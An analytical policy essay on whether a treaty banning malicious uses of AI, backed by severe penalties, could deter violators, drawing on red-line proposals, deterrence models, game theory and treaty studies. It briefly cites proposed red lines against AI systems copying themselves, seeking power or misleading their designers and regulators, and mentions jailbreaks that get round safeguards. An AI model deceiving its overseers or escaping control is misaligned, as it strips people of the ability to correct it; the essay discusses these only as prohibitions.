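# Can an Enforceable Global Protocol Deter Malicious Uses of AI?

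## The proposal to ban uses of AI instead of controlling chips

International rules on artificial intelligence (AI) can restrict AI chips, the specialised processors on which developers train and run AI models, or they can restrict what people do with AI. A rule based on the number of chips burdens a pharmaceutical laboratory that uses several thousand of them to design medicines, but misses a group of six people who rent a few by the hour to look for a way to make a virus more contagious. A ban on harmful uses makes the group's work a crime without affecting the laboratory, but it can be enforced only if somebody finds out what the group is doing.

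Under a use-based protocol, states would agree on a short list of things that nobody may do with AI, such as making a biological weapon or launching a lethal attack without human control, and would punish violators so heavily that nobody would gain by trying. A protocol here means a binding agreement between states, often one that adds to an existing treaty. These bans would be red lines, which nobody may cross whatever the benefit, unlike risks that a regulator weighs against advantages. Anyone could still buy chips and train models. The scheme relies on deterrence by punishment, which makes a penalty likely and severe, whereas export controls on chips are a form of deterrence by denial, which makes the act itself harder or less likely to succeed.

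### Who has argued for it

Most of the reasons for preferring such a scheme come from critics of American chip policy. In October 2022 the US government began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it widened the restrictions over the next two years. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review in mid-2025, criticizes this policy at length. The essay is evidently by the technology analyst Paul Triolo, since its author mentions having written on the subject with the entrepreneur Alvin Graylin, and Triolo and Graylin are both named on *There Can Be No Winners in a US-China AI Arms Race* (2025). Triolo argues that people who first wanted to restrict computing power to guard against misuse in general later aimed the idea at China. He puts the cost to the semiconductor industry at hundreds of billions of dollars, without showing a calculation, and also cites China's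 retaliatory curbs on rare earths. He complains that the designers of the controls dwell on speculative dangers and ignore what AI could do for medicine or climate science in China.

He proposes talks between Washington and Beijing, a revival of the safety process that Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023, a place for Chinese firms in the industry's safety bodies, and open publication of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He does not propose a ban on uses. Publishing weights would make such a ban harder to police, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision.

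In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026), Graylin comes nearer to this proposal by asking Washington to narrow its export controls to military, cyber, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. He reports that American models' lead over Chinese ones shrank from 12–14 months to two or three as the controls tightened. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because nobody knows how wide the gap would have been without controls, and he concedes that limits on chipmaking tools have had some effect in the short run. His other argument bears more directly on a ban on uses. He writes that the "bigger and more certain threat" is misuse by hackers and terrorists, who need little hardware. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he gave the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.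 By his account, it has 93 million parameters (adjustable numbers, of which the largest models have over a trillion) and runs on a laptop.

Chip controls could not cover that laptop. But predicting a protein's shape is far from making a weapon, and Graylin himself places the danger at synthesis, when someone turns a design into a physical molecule or virus. He wants the United States and China, whose companies make most of the synthesis machines, to programme the machines to reject dangerous sequences, which is again a form of denial. He favours targeted controls and shared intelligence, but does not propose a global protocol or a schedule of penalties.

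Triolo has elsewhere spoken of red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, which quotes him, judges the list too ambitious for the next phase of talks. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* records that during President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the "two AI superpowers" would set up a protocol. Going by GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, he meant a protocol on who gets the most advanced models, not on how they are used.

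The full proposal, which would ban certain uses of AI worldwide, set penalties severe enough to deter them and leave chips alone, therefore combines ideas from two groups. Critics of chip controls supply the reasons for leaving chips alone. The bans and the means of enforcing them come from scientists and campaigners who want red lines for AI, most of whom don't object to controls on computing power.

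### Four kinds of limit

Writers on red lines use the term for several different things. The table gives one example of each.

| The rule limits | Example | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | Nobody may deploy a weapon that kills people without meaningful human control | Whoever uses the system |
| Behaviour | An AI system may not copy itself without human approval | The developer, through design |
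| Capabilities | A developer halts work on a model with a critical level of skill in cyberattack until safeguards exist | The developer, before release |
| Compute (chips or the amount of computation) | A chip stops working when an authority revokes its licence | Owners and makers of hardware |

The distinction between limiting how people use AI and limiting how AI behaves matters most for deterrence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and other members of an advisory council explained it in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*. A limit on uses constrains people, so governments would typically enforce it like other laws, with penalties after the fact. A limit on behaviour applies to the system whatever its user orders, and may call for design requirements before anyone switches the system on. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*,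 an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, gives an example of each. A ban on using AI for mass surveillance in public spaces forbids the deployment but leaves the system capable of it. The matching behavioural rule would require a system that cannot conduct public surveillance, even when a user asks for help with something legitimate, and that withstands "jailbreaks", prompts that get round its safeguards. The essay adds that fines and prison may address some harms but cannot deter behaviour that ends in an irreversible loss of human control.

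Capability limits apply even earlier, before any misuse. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats red lines as thresholds in what a system can do or in its propensity to behave dangerously.

Inspectors can count compute, which they can't do with the other three. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recommends controlling compute for this reason, but only for military systems, where the paper hypothesizes that scale tracks danger more closely than in AI generally. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes building enforcement into the hardware, so that an authority could revoke a licence, or throttle or disable a chip run outside approved limits. Such a system can act without a trial and before any harm occurs. But it requires a register of the world's chips, and it may not detect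 misuse by a group that rents a few chips from a licensed owner.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that existing prohibitions target uses of AI more often than capabilities, and that prohibitions on uses are easier to enforce strictly. About half of the prohibitions on uses are in binding law, and only about half specify a way to detect violations.

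### The Beijing statement and the Global Call

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together leading scientists from China and the West, met in Beijing in March 2024 and produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The statement names five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. No system should take actions to unduly increase its power. No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. No system should autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm. Finally, no system should consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

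Each of the five lines begins with what an AI system may not do. The line on weapons comes closest to addressing malicious use, but it places the duty on the system, and so on its developer, and doesn't mention the terrorist who asks for help. The enforcement plan also focuses on developers and countries. The IDAIS scientists wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability, and developers to have to prove their systems safe. Countries would lose access to global markets if an international audit found their rules below standard. That is a real penalty, but it would fall on a country with lax regulation, not on the person behind an attack.

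The Global Call for AI Red Lines, the campaign with the widest backing, began on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. Two civil-society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage it. Its signatories, who cannot bind any state, urge governments to agree on red lines "with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. Governments had not done so by early October 2026. More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations backed the call at its launch, and the totals later passed 300 and 90. The signatories include 15 winners of the Nobel or Turing prizes, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI. Former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia also signed, as did Ahmet Üzümcü, who once directed the body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, several professors at Tsinghua University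 in Beijing, and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The Global Call lists dangers, from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, but contains no red line. Critics said that a demand for unspecified red lines is hard to distinguish from a demand for good regulation, and that people who want very different rules could all sign it. The organisers offer examples in an attached list of questions and answers, but warn that the campaign endorses none of them and that scientists and diplomats must settle the wording. The critics found the examples little better, since several have no identifiable point at which a system or a user crosses the line. One organiser answered that naming lines at the outset would probably have made the project fail, and that the team itself was unsure how to word them. This was a sensible way to collect signatures, but it put off the hardest part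 of the work, which is defining the offences before anyone can attach penalties to them.

The Global Call's examples show how unsettled the distinction between uses and behaviours is. The uses its organisers list are handing nuclear launch authority to AI, lethal weapons without meaningful human control, mass surveillance and social scoring, undisclosed impersonation of humans, sexual abuse material and manipulation involving children, and persuasion of whole populations by systems that surpass human experts. They list help with weapons of mass destruction and the uncontrolled release of cyberattack agents as behaviours, although a malicious person would usually give the orders in both cases. So for a biological weapon, the standard example of malicious use, the organisers would regulate whoever deploys the AI system.

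The campaign's timetable was also more modest than the headline. By the end of 2026 it hoped for either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing states to open them, with a binding treaty to follow later. The campaign held six workshops and reported that the same six subjects came up at each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that mass surveillance is missing from the six even though the campaign uses it as an example. The paper also reports that participants at the Seventh Athens Roundtable, which the campaign counts among its workshops, listed the six subjects plus human rights and justice, and the autonomous control of critical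 infrastructure.

### What "global" and "enforceable" would require

A ban on uses is global when a violator cannot escape it through another country. If one well-connected country stays out, the group with the rented chips can move there or rent from there. The organisers of the Global Call make a similar point about companies, which could relocate to the least strict jurisdiction. A ban can do some good without universal membership, but each state that stays out is a possible refuge, and states that want to break the rules have the strongest reason to stay out.

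An enforceable ban needs a definition that a court can apply, a way to discover breaches, and someone able and willing to punish them. The organisers outline three levels of enforcement: a treaty to harmonise the rules, national governments that write them into domestic law and impose "severe penalties", and an international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. This plan works best against companies and people that a functioning government can reach. It has no provision for a government that breaks the rules itself. Other states would have to use sanctions or force against it.

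Possible violators differ in what they stand to lose. A state's territory, trade and armed forces are all open to reprisal. Graylin thinks this restrains governments, which have pointed weapons at one another for decades and mostly held back, but not terrorists. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that some terrorists may even want retribution because it brings recognition. His interviewer, James Lindsay, objected that hackers want cash. Both can be right, since an organised group may be a criminal business that weighs what it could lose, or a movement that welcomes martyrdom. An individual acting alone might have either motive, with fewer resources and fewer accomplices to betray him. Graylin draws on long experience in the industry and cites no data on how any of these people respond to threats.

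The sketch faces three obstacles to becoming a working deterrent. The first is attribution, which means establishing who carried out an act with enough confidence to justify a response. The six people in the opening example might work through rented machines in a third country, and nothing in their virus would identify them. Blaming the wrong party could be worse than not responding, so Graylin wants a hotline to keep either Washington or Beijing from mistaking a terrorist attack for an attack by the other.

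Verification means checking that parties are keeping the agreement. Inspectors can count missiles, but a use of AI may leave nothing except a record on the user's own computer. Graylin notes that the makers of open-weight models cannot track in detail what people do with them. He estimates that one Chinese family of such models, Alibaba's Qwen, has about 200,000 variants.

Finally, defection is breaking an agreement, openly or in secret, while others keep it. The Center for American Progress reports that on 8 September 2026 Bessent rejected a pause in AI development, saying "the Chinese won't pause". The same reasoning applies to any promise that a country could gain an advantage by breaking. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* calls China's record of keeping arms control commitments poor. Graylin replies that the two countries are playing a repeated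 game, in which each sees what the other does and can respond in kind. His argument fits chip trade and model releases, which happen in the open, but it is weaker for secret weapons programmes, where the temptation to defect is likely to be strongest. How far defection would undermine a ban on uses therefore depends heavily on verification.

### Two specimen clauses

Much of the difficulty appears only when someone tries to write the rule. The two clauses below are illustrations and don't come from any treaty or official draft.

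> *This illustrative clause covers biological weapons.* No person or State shall use an AI system to develop, produce or acquire a biological agent or toxin for non-peaceful purposes. Each Party shall make such use a serious crime and prosecute or extradite any suspect on its territory.

The phrase about peaceful purposes follows the general-purpose criterion, the drafting rule by which the existing bans on biological and chemical weapons forbid things based on their purpose. The phrase protects vaccine research. It also means that if a vaccine team and a weapons team ask the same model the same question and get the same answer, only the weapons team has committed a crime.

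The phrase "use an AI system" is no clearer. Suppose a trained microbiologist working from textbooks asks a chatbot to explain one failed step. Russell and his co-authors encountered this problem at the World Economic Forum, because what counts as effective advice on such weapons depends on the recipient's intent and background knowledge. A drafter could require that the model gave substantial uplift, meaning that it increased the user's ability to do the task compared with other tools. The prosecutor would then have to prove what the accused could have done without the model.

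The clause also leaves open when the crime is complete. If asking a chatbot a question is enough, the law will cover students and novelists. If the crime requires a living culture, the clause adds little to the existing ban on the weapon itself, which applies whatever tools the maker used. The clause would be useful at a stage between these two, perhaps when a person who intends to make a weapon orders genetic material that a model helped to design. It also leaves open whether a company that publishes an open-weight model shares responsibility for the offence.

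For example, a ban on autonomous attacks could read: "No person or State shall attack people with a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control. The person who orders the attack and the State whose forces carry it out shall both be responsible for a breach."

This ban depends on what counts as "meaningful" control. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* recommends starting with one clearly acceptable case and one clearly unacceptable case, then studying particular cases to narrow the uncertain range between them. A soldier who watches a live picture, picks out an enemy vehicle and can call the missile back is an acceptable case, and a machine that anyone can leave in a city for a month to shoot at whoever passes is an unacceptable one. The uncertain cases include an officer who approves a hundred targets an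 hour from a software-generated list, and a commander who sends a drone to search a few square kilometres of front line where he has good reason to expect only enemy troops.

The phrase "attack human beings" also leaves a gap, because a missile that homes in on radar signals attacks equipment but kills the crew. Supporters of red lines also disagree about whether armies should be exempt. The World Economic Forum article's red line against physical attacks by AI systems allows a possible exception for regulated military use that complies with the laws of war. The example in the Global Call allows no exception unless a human keeps meaningful control. Russell helped write the World Economic Forum article and signed the Global Call.

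The most awkward case arises when an operator chooses a target, jamming cuts the drone's radio link, and software completes the attack. If the drone hits the chosen target, most people would say the operator controlled the attack. If the target has moved and the drone attacks something similar nearby, the weapon has selected a target after activation, and the operator may not know it. Investigators who have only the wreckage may be unable to tell which happened.

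## What theory says about when a penalty deters

If investigators cannot tell from a drone's wreckage whether the drone or its operator chose the target, a court will struggle to convict anyone. An operator who knows this has little reason to fear the treaty's sentence, however long it is. People fear a penalty less when they are more likely to escape it, and economists and strategists have modelled how much less. Their models also define precisely what it means to punish violators so heavily that nobody would gain by trying.

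### How heavy a penalty has to be

The simplest of these models comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects more utility (how much he values an outcome) from it than from spending his time and resources on something else. On this view, criminals have much the same motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different things. If p is the probability of conviction, Y the gain from the offence and f the penalty, the offender's expected utility is p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y), where U converts gains and losses into utility. The first term covers the case in which he is convicted, and the second the case in which he isn't. Raising either p or f lowers his expected utility.

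For an international ban it helps to split p into its parts, because several things have to go right before anyone suffers a penalty. In a simplified version of Becker's model, a violator acts if

s·B > C + d·a·e·S

B is the benefit the violator would get from a successful violation, and s is the probability that the attempt succeeds. C is the cost of the attempt in money, time and danger, whether or not the violator is punished. S is the size of the penalty. d is the probability that someone detects the violation, a is the probability that investigators then attribute it to the right party, and e is the probability that a court or government then carries out the penalty. The product of d, a and e is the probability that the violator is punished. A penalty is prohibitively costly when S exceeds (s·B − C) ÷ (d·a·e).

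The table applies this to a violator who values success at 100, using illustrative figures and arbitrary units. At the start, detection has a 50% chance, attribution 60% and enforcement 50%, so the violator has a 15% chance of being penalized.

| Situation | s | C | d·a·e | S must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.5 | 10 | 0.15 | 267 |
| AI makes the attempt cheaper | 0.5 | 5 | 0.15 | 300 |
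| AI also makes success likelier | 0.8 | 5 | 0.15 | 500 |
| The same, with attribution and enforcement at 90% | 0.8 | 5 | 0.405 | 185 |

Even without AI, the penalty has to be more than two and a half times what the violator hopes to gain. AI nearly doubles the required penalty, mostly by raising the chance of success. The lower cost alone raises the required penalty only from 267 to 300. Experiments are needed to find out whether real AI systems raise anyone's chance of success by this much. If they do, a penalty that used to be heavy enough will stop deterring people even if the law hasn't changed.

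Better attribution and enforcement lower the required penalty from 500 to 185, which is less than it was before AI. Research on AI agreements has concentrated on d, but in the inequality even perfect detection adds no deterrence if e is zero. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce such agreements, ends its analysis at the detection of a violation and leaves open what response should follow and what would make that response deter.

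### Severity and certainty

If only the product d·a·e·S in the inequality matters, governments can spend less on inspectors and investigators and threaten a harsher punishment instead. Becker showed that this would be the cheapest policy if offenders were indifferent to risk, but he doubted that they are. A 15% chance of losing 500 and a 75% chance of losing 100 both mean an average loss of 75, but someone who likes to gamble will prefer the 15% chance of losing 500. Such a person responds more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity. Becker cited studies of seven serious crimes in the United States which found that the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of punishment. Those were crimes like burglary and car theft, and people who want to make a biological weapon may behave differently. Still, his evidence gives little support to a scheme that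 relies mainly on the size of the penalty.

Severity can also undermine enforcement. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when they find the punishment excessive, in which case e falls as S rises. Suppose a treaty doubles its penalty from 300 to 600 and governments become half as likely to impose it. The expected penalty is 45 in both cases, so the harsher treaty deters no better. Governments have more reason to hesitate than juries do, since a trade embargo or a military strike also hurts the country that carries it out.

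Deterrence depends on what the violator believes. Becker's approach does not require people to know the true odds or to calculate quickly. If the violator in the table's third row thinks he has a 5% chance of detection instead of 50%, the penalty must exceed 5,000 to stop him. This matters for a ban on uses of AI because much of the detection would rely on secret intelligence. A government that hides its ability to detect violations catches more offenders but deters fewer people from offending.

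### Blaming the wrong party

In the inequality, failed attribution means only that the guilty go unpunished. It can also mean that the innocent are punished, which weakens deterrence in a less obvious way. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender facing several potential attackers, with cyberattacks as the main application. The defender must decide whom to retaliate against, if anyone, based on a signal that may miss an attack, report one that never happened or identify the wrong attacker.

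An attacker in this model is deterred only by how much attacking raises his risk of retaliation. Suppose a government has a 5% chance of suffering the penalty even when nobody has attacked, perhaps because its rivals mistake a natural outbreak for a weapon. If it attacks, its chance of suffering the penalty is still 15%, so the attack adds only ten percentage points, and the penalty needed in the table's third row rises from 500 to 750.

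In the model, when one party attacks more often, the defender suspects it more and everyone else less, so the others can attack with less fear of retaliation. Baliga and colleagues give the example of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, where, according to American authorities, Russian military intelligence disrupted the opening ceremony using North Korean internet addresses. Defenders can also blame a state for attacks by individuals. In 1998, three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel broke into US Defense Department computers. The department blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks appeared to come from.

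Better attribution doesn't always strengthen deterrence. In the model, reducing false alarms strengthens it, but detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute can weaken it, and so can waiting for too much certainty before retaliating. A defender does best by committing in advance to a retaliation policy, though it may want to promise a milder response when the evidence is ambiguous. Added pressure works on adversaries whose attacks are easy to trace or who have much to lose, so the defender should direct it at them, even if others are more aggressive. A global protocol with one severe penalty for every violator would go against this advice. But the model has only one defender, and there are other reasons for a treaty to treat its parties alike, such as persuading them to join.

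### Punishment, denial and people who do not fear penalties

Schaub (2009) explains that punishment and denial both work through the same comparison. In the inequality, punishment changes S and the three probabilities in front of it, while denial changes the other terms. For example, a company that refuses to synthesise dangerous genetic sequences lowers s and raises C for anyone trying to build a virus, and a stockpile of vaccines lowers B.

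If such measures cut the chance of success in the table's third row from 0.8 to 0.2, the required penalty drops from 500 to 100. At a chance of 0.05, the expected gain is 5, which is no more than the attempt costs, so the violator has no reason to act even without a penalty. Punishment cannot achieve this because it depends on someone finding the offender and acting. But punishment spares the innocent if the attribution is right, whereas a screening rule delays a vaccine laboratory's order as well as a terrorist's. This advantage is worth much less against people who do not fear the penalty.

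Raising S does not deter an attacker who expects to die in the attack, because he has already given up everything a court could take from him. An attacker nobody can find also faces no expected penalty. If the chance of correct attribution is 1% instead of 60%, the penalty in the third row must exceed 30,000. For an attacker who wants mass death for its own sake, B may have no practical limit. At a B of 10,000, the penalty must exceed 53,300. He may also regard a violent response as recognition, as Graylin suggested of some terrorists, in which case raising S would encourage him to attack.

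Even an ordinary criminal can lose only so much, so deterring individuals with "severe penalties" depends mostly on police work. If a criminal's freedom, property and reputation are together worth 150 to him, no treaty can threaten him with a loss of 500. With the third row's figures, the only way to deter him by punishment is to raise his chance of being punished to at least 50%, which requires a chance of about 80% at each of the three steps.

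Organised groups are more exposed to threats than lone attackers. A suicide attacker may be impossible to deter, but he usually depends on others for money, supplies and a safe house, and those people may want to live. Governments can also threaten the state that shelters a group, which scholars of terrorism call triadic deterrence. Both methods require an organisation with enough connections to threaten. AI could make them less useful if it replaced some of the experts and accomplices a lone attacker would otherwise have to recruit.

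The number of undeterred people matters as much as their motives. Suppose a penalty deters nine out of ten of 10,000 potential attackers, which would be a great success by the usual standards of law enforcement. If each of the remaining 1,000 makes one attempt with a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. That leaves a 63% chance of at least one successful attack.

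Cutting each person's chance of success by a factor of ten, to 0.01%, reduces the risk that at least one succeeds to about 10%. If AI tripled each person's chance, to 0.3%, that risk would rise to 95%. The calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If all 1,000 people relied on the same AI model or supplier, their attempts would tend to succeed or fail together, making at least one success less likely but several at once more likely. Either way, punishment is a poor defence against a large population of potential attackers when a single success is a catastrophe. It is better suited to deterring states, because there are fewer than 200 of them and all have a known location.

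### Bans between states as a repeated game

A government that breaks a ban is seldom taken to court. Other governments have to enforce the agreement themselves, often by withdrawing their own cooperation, and theorists commonly model this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a simple example, two states have promised not to use a weapon, and in each round, which might be a year, each either complies or cheats. Both receive a reward R if both comply and a lower payoff P if both cheat. If only one cheats, it receives T, for temptation, which is higher than R, and the other receives the lowest payoff of all. Cheating therefore gives a state a higher payoff in that round whatever the other does. Jervis (1978) pointed out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that cheating is the only rational choice if the two play the game only once.

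Repetition changes the calculation because cheating now can end cooperation later. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a government puts on the next round's payoff compared with this round's. Suppose that each state complies until it discovers cheating and then cheats for good, and that discovery takes L rounds. A state that always complies receives R in every round, which is worth R ÷ (1 − δ) in total. A cheat receives T for the first L rounds and P ever after, which is worth [T(1 − δ^L) + P·δ^L] ÷ (1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when R ≥ T − δ^L(T − P), or

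δ^L ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If the other state notices cheating at once, so that L = 1, any government that values next year at least half as much as this year will comply. If cheating goes unnoticed for four years, δ must be at least 0.84, and if it goes unnoticed for ten, at least 0.93. The risk of losing office can keep a leader's δ below these values. A leader who cares only about his time in office, and has a one-in-five chance of losing it each year, has a δ of at most 0.8. He might keep the ban if cheating would be discovered within three years, but not if it would take four.

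Heavier punishment works here by lowering P. If other states added sanctions that reduced P from 1 to −3, the right-hand side would fall to 0.25, and a government facing a four-year delay would need a δ of only 0.71. Halving the delay to two years, with the original payoffs, would also lower the required δ to 0.71. Faster verification can therefore substitute for a harsher penalty, without requiring anyone to maintain expensive sanctions indefinitely.

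The game assumes later rounds in which to retaliate, but a cheat that finishes its weapon first may be able to prevent them. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studied this problem for an agreement between two countries to pause the development of advanced AI. Inspectors have a limited time to find a secret programme before it is too late to respond. The chance of timely discovery needed to make cheating unattractive is the same fraction, (T − R) ÷ (T − P), which is about 32% with Gan's payoffs. A rational government would hold back at those odds, but one that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of not being discovered in time.

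That is an uncomfortable margin for a weapon that could kill millions. By Gan's formula, cutting the cheat's chance of success to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring, several times more than either country in his example would accept. The time available to respond also shrinks as computing power grows during the pause, from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years. Gan's payoffs are illustrative, not estimated, and his agreement restricts development rather than use. Other numbers would still leave a gap between deterring a breach and preventing it, unless the fraction came close to one.

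Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that when a government cares about the distant future, it is easier to hold to an agreement but has more reason to delay signing one. States have to agree on terms before they can enforce them, and a government that expects to live with the terms for longer has more to gain from holding out for better ones. Negotiators who disagree over what "meaningful human control" means may therefore be stalling because they take the rule seriously.

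### Which game describes which weapon

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state would like to be the only one with the weapon. But some weapons are so dangerous to their owners, or so useless, that a state would rather do without them if it could be sure others would too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each prefers his share of the stag to a rabbit, but will chase a rabbit if he thinks another hunter is about to.

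Jervis ranks the outcomes for a state in this position from best to worst: everyone disarms, it alone has arms, everyone has them, and it alone has none. R is now greater than T, so T − R is negative and the condition for cooperation holds no matter how impatient the government is or how slow the inspectors are. No penalty is necessary, but cooperation can still collapse because of mistrust. If the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 1 and 0, a state will abstain when it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. If being the only one without the weapon would be a disaster, worth −6 instead of 0, it needs to be 87.5% sure. Jervis's example is a starving hunter, who may chase a rabbit instead of helping to catch the stag, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. Verification in a stag hunt reassures honest states, which is easier than deterring dishonest ones.

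*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this game, which it calls a trust dilemma, to the race to build the most powerful AI systems. It argues that the race is so dangerous that each side would prefer to cooperate if it could count on the other to do the same. A similar argument applies to biological weapons, at least for most states. An army cannot aim a contagious disease or control how far it spreads, and the disease may come back to the country that released it. A state that already has a modern air force, let alone nuclear weapons, also gains little by adding biological weapons.

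Some states, however, might want a biological weapon even if nobody else had one. A weak state might have no other way to threaten a strong one, and a government might want a deniable means of assassination. AI could add to these exceptions by helping a state design an agent that spared its own population or vaccinate its people in secret beforehand. T might then rise above R, and the state would be tempted to cheat even if it trusted others to comply, so a ban that now needs only reassurance could need a penalty.

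Autonomous weapons look more like a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing how AI models handle such games, includes one in which a defence minister negotiates with a rival over drones that kill without human confirmation. If both countries limit the drones, they keep rough military parity and lower the risk of accidental escalation. If only one does, the other gains a decisive edge in the air. If neither does, they pay for a dangerous arms race. The scenario was written to fit the game, so it is not evidence of what real defence ministers want. But the temptation not to limit the drones is plausible, because a drone that can finish its attack after jamming cuts its radio link is useful on the first day of a war.

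Fearon warns that analysts who pick a game for each issue build most of their argument into their assumptions about what states prefer. That warning applies to "autonomous weapons", which is probably too broad a category for a single game. Both sides may want to keep software out of decisions to launch nuclear missiles, since an error could destroy them both, but each still wants drones that keep working when jammed. A treaty on launch decisions would therefore be easier than one on drones.

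### Punishing a nuclear power

All of this assumes that somebody is willing to punish. Baliga and colleagues explicitly assume that the defender would want to retaliate if it knew who was responsible. Against a nuclear power, that assumption may be false. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council all have nuclear weapons, and any of them can veto sanctions against itself. If the chance of enforcement, e, is 5% instead of 50%, the penalty in the table's third row must exceed 5,000. A threat on that scale probably means war, which makes it harder to believe and lowers e further. If this argument is right, a protocol would deter only countries too weak to resist it.

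Reciprocity offers a way to punish a nuclear power without defeating it. Fearon gives the example of spy satellites. Each superpower could leave the other's satellites alone because it knew that attacking them would lead to an attack on its own. A threat like this requires no court or coalition, and it is proportionate to the offence, so carrying it out is unlikely to start a nuclear war. Graylin relies on the same logic when he describes Washington and Beijing as playing a repeated game.

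For the threat to be credible, the victim must be better off retaliating than doing nothing. In Gan's example, a country that catches its rival cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting its own programme and 0.6 by waiting, so it restarts. Autonomous weapons can meet this test, because an army whose enemy has removed human control can recover some of the lost ground by doing the same, though this ends the ban. Biological weapons usually fail it. Most states are willing to give them up because they see no use for them, so their rivals know they would gain nothing by building them in retaliation.

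The protocol would have to threaten something else, such as trade, finance or access to technology. Jervis thought that cooperation is safest when a state loses little if others cheat but loses a lot in the long run if the arrangement breaks down. A country that imports advanced chips every year has much more to lose by breaking the rules than one already under an embargo. This is an argument for the proposal to leave the chip trade alone, though its supporters rarely make it. Vaccines and stocks of protective equipment help meet the other half of Jervis's condition by limiting the harm a cheat can do.

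Open trade also leaves a state that cheats better equipped. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests judging agreements about the AI race by how much each would improve the first defector's chance of winning. By that standard, a ban on uses is worse than a limit on computing power. A state that breaks a ban on uses already has the chips, models and engineers, so it can start immediately, whereas one that breaks a limit on computing power may first have to buy or build more chips, which takes time and which others may notice.

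## Whether treaties and sanctions change behaviour

A state can break a ban on malicious uses of AI at once with chips it already owns, so the threat of a penalty has to deter it beforehand. Researchers have often measured whether treaties and sanctions change what governments do. Little of their evidence concerns weapons and none concerns AI, but it gives a rough idea of how much a treaty with penalties can achieve.

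### Treaties with and without penalties

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) combined the research on multilateral treaties in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that his team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. Only 82 gave enough detail for the team to pool their results. Those 82 studies covered 53 treaties, according to his co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, out of more than 250,000 that exist.

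The studies measured things as different as trade flows and child labour, so the team compared them by converting each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose one treaty raises trade by 4%, with a standard error of 1%, and another cuts weapons stocks by 30%, with a standard error of 20%. The first has a Z of 4, while the second has a Z of 1.5, which statisticians would not usually distinguish from no effect. A high Z therefore means strong evidence of an effect, which may be small. This measure favours trade treaties, because governments publish detailed trade figures every year but keep their weapons secret.

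Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that some of these treaties may seem ineffective only because they lack rigorous studies. This is likely true of weapons bans, because few non-members remain for comparison when nearly every country has joined a treaty, and secret programmes are missing from the data until they are discovered.

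The team also compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only treaties with enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, did better than the rest. This supports the view that detecting violations achieves little if nobody punishes them. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* had listed enforcement among the team's planned comparisons, so the team did not find the pattern by searching the data.

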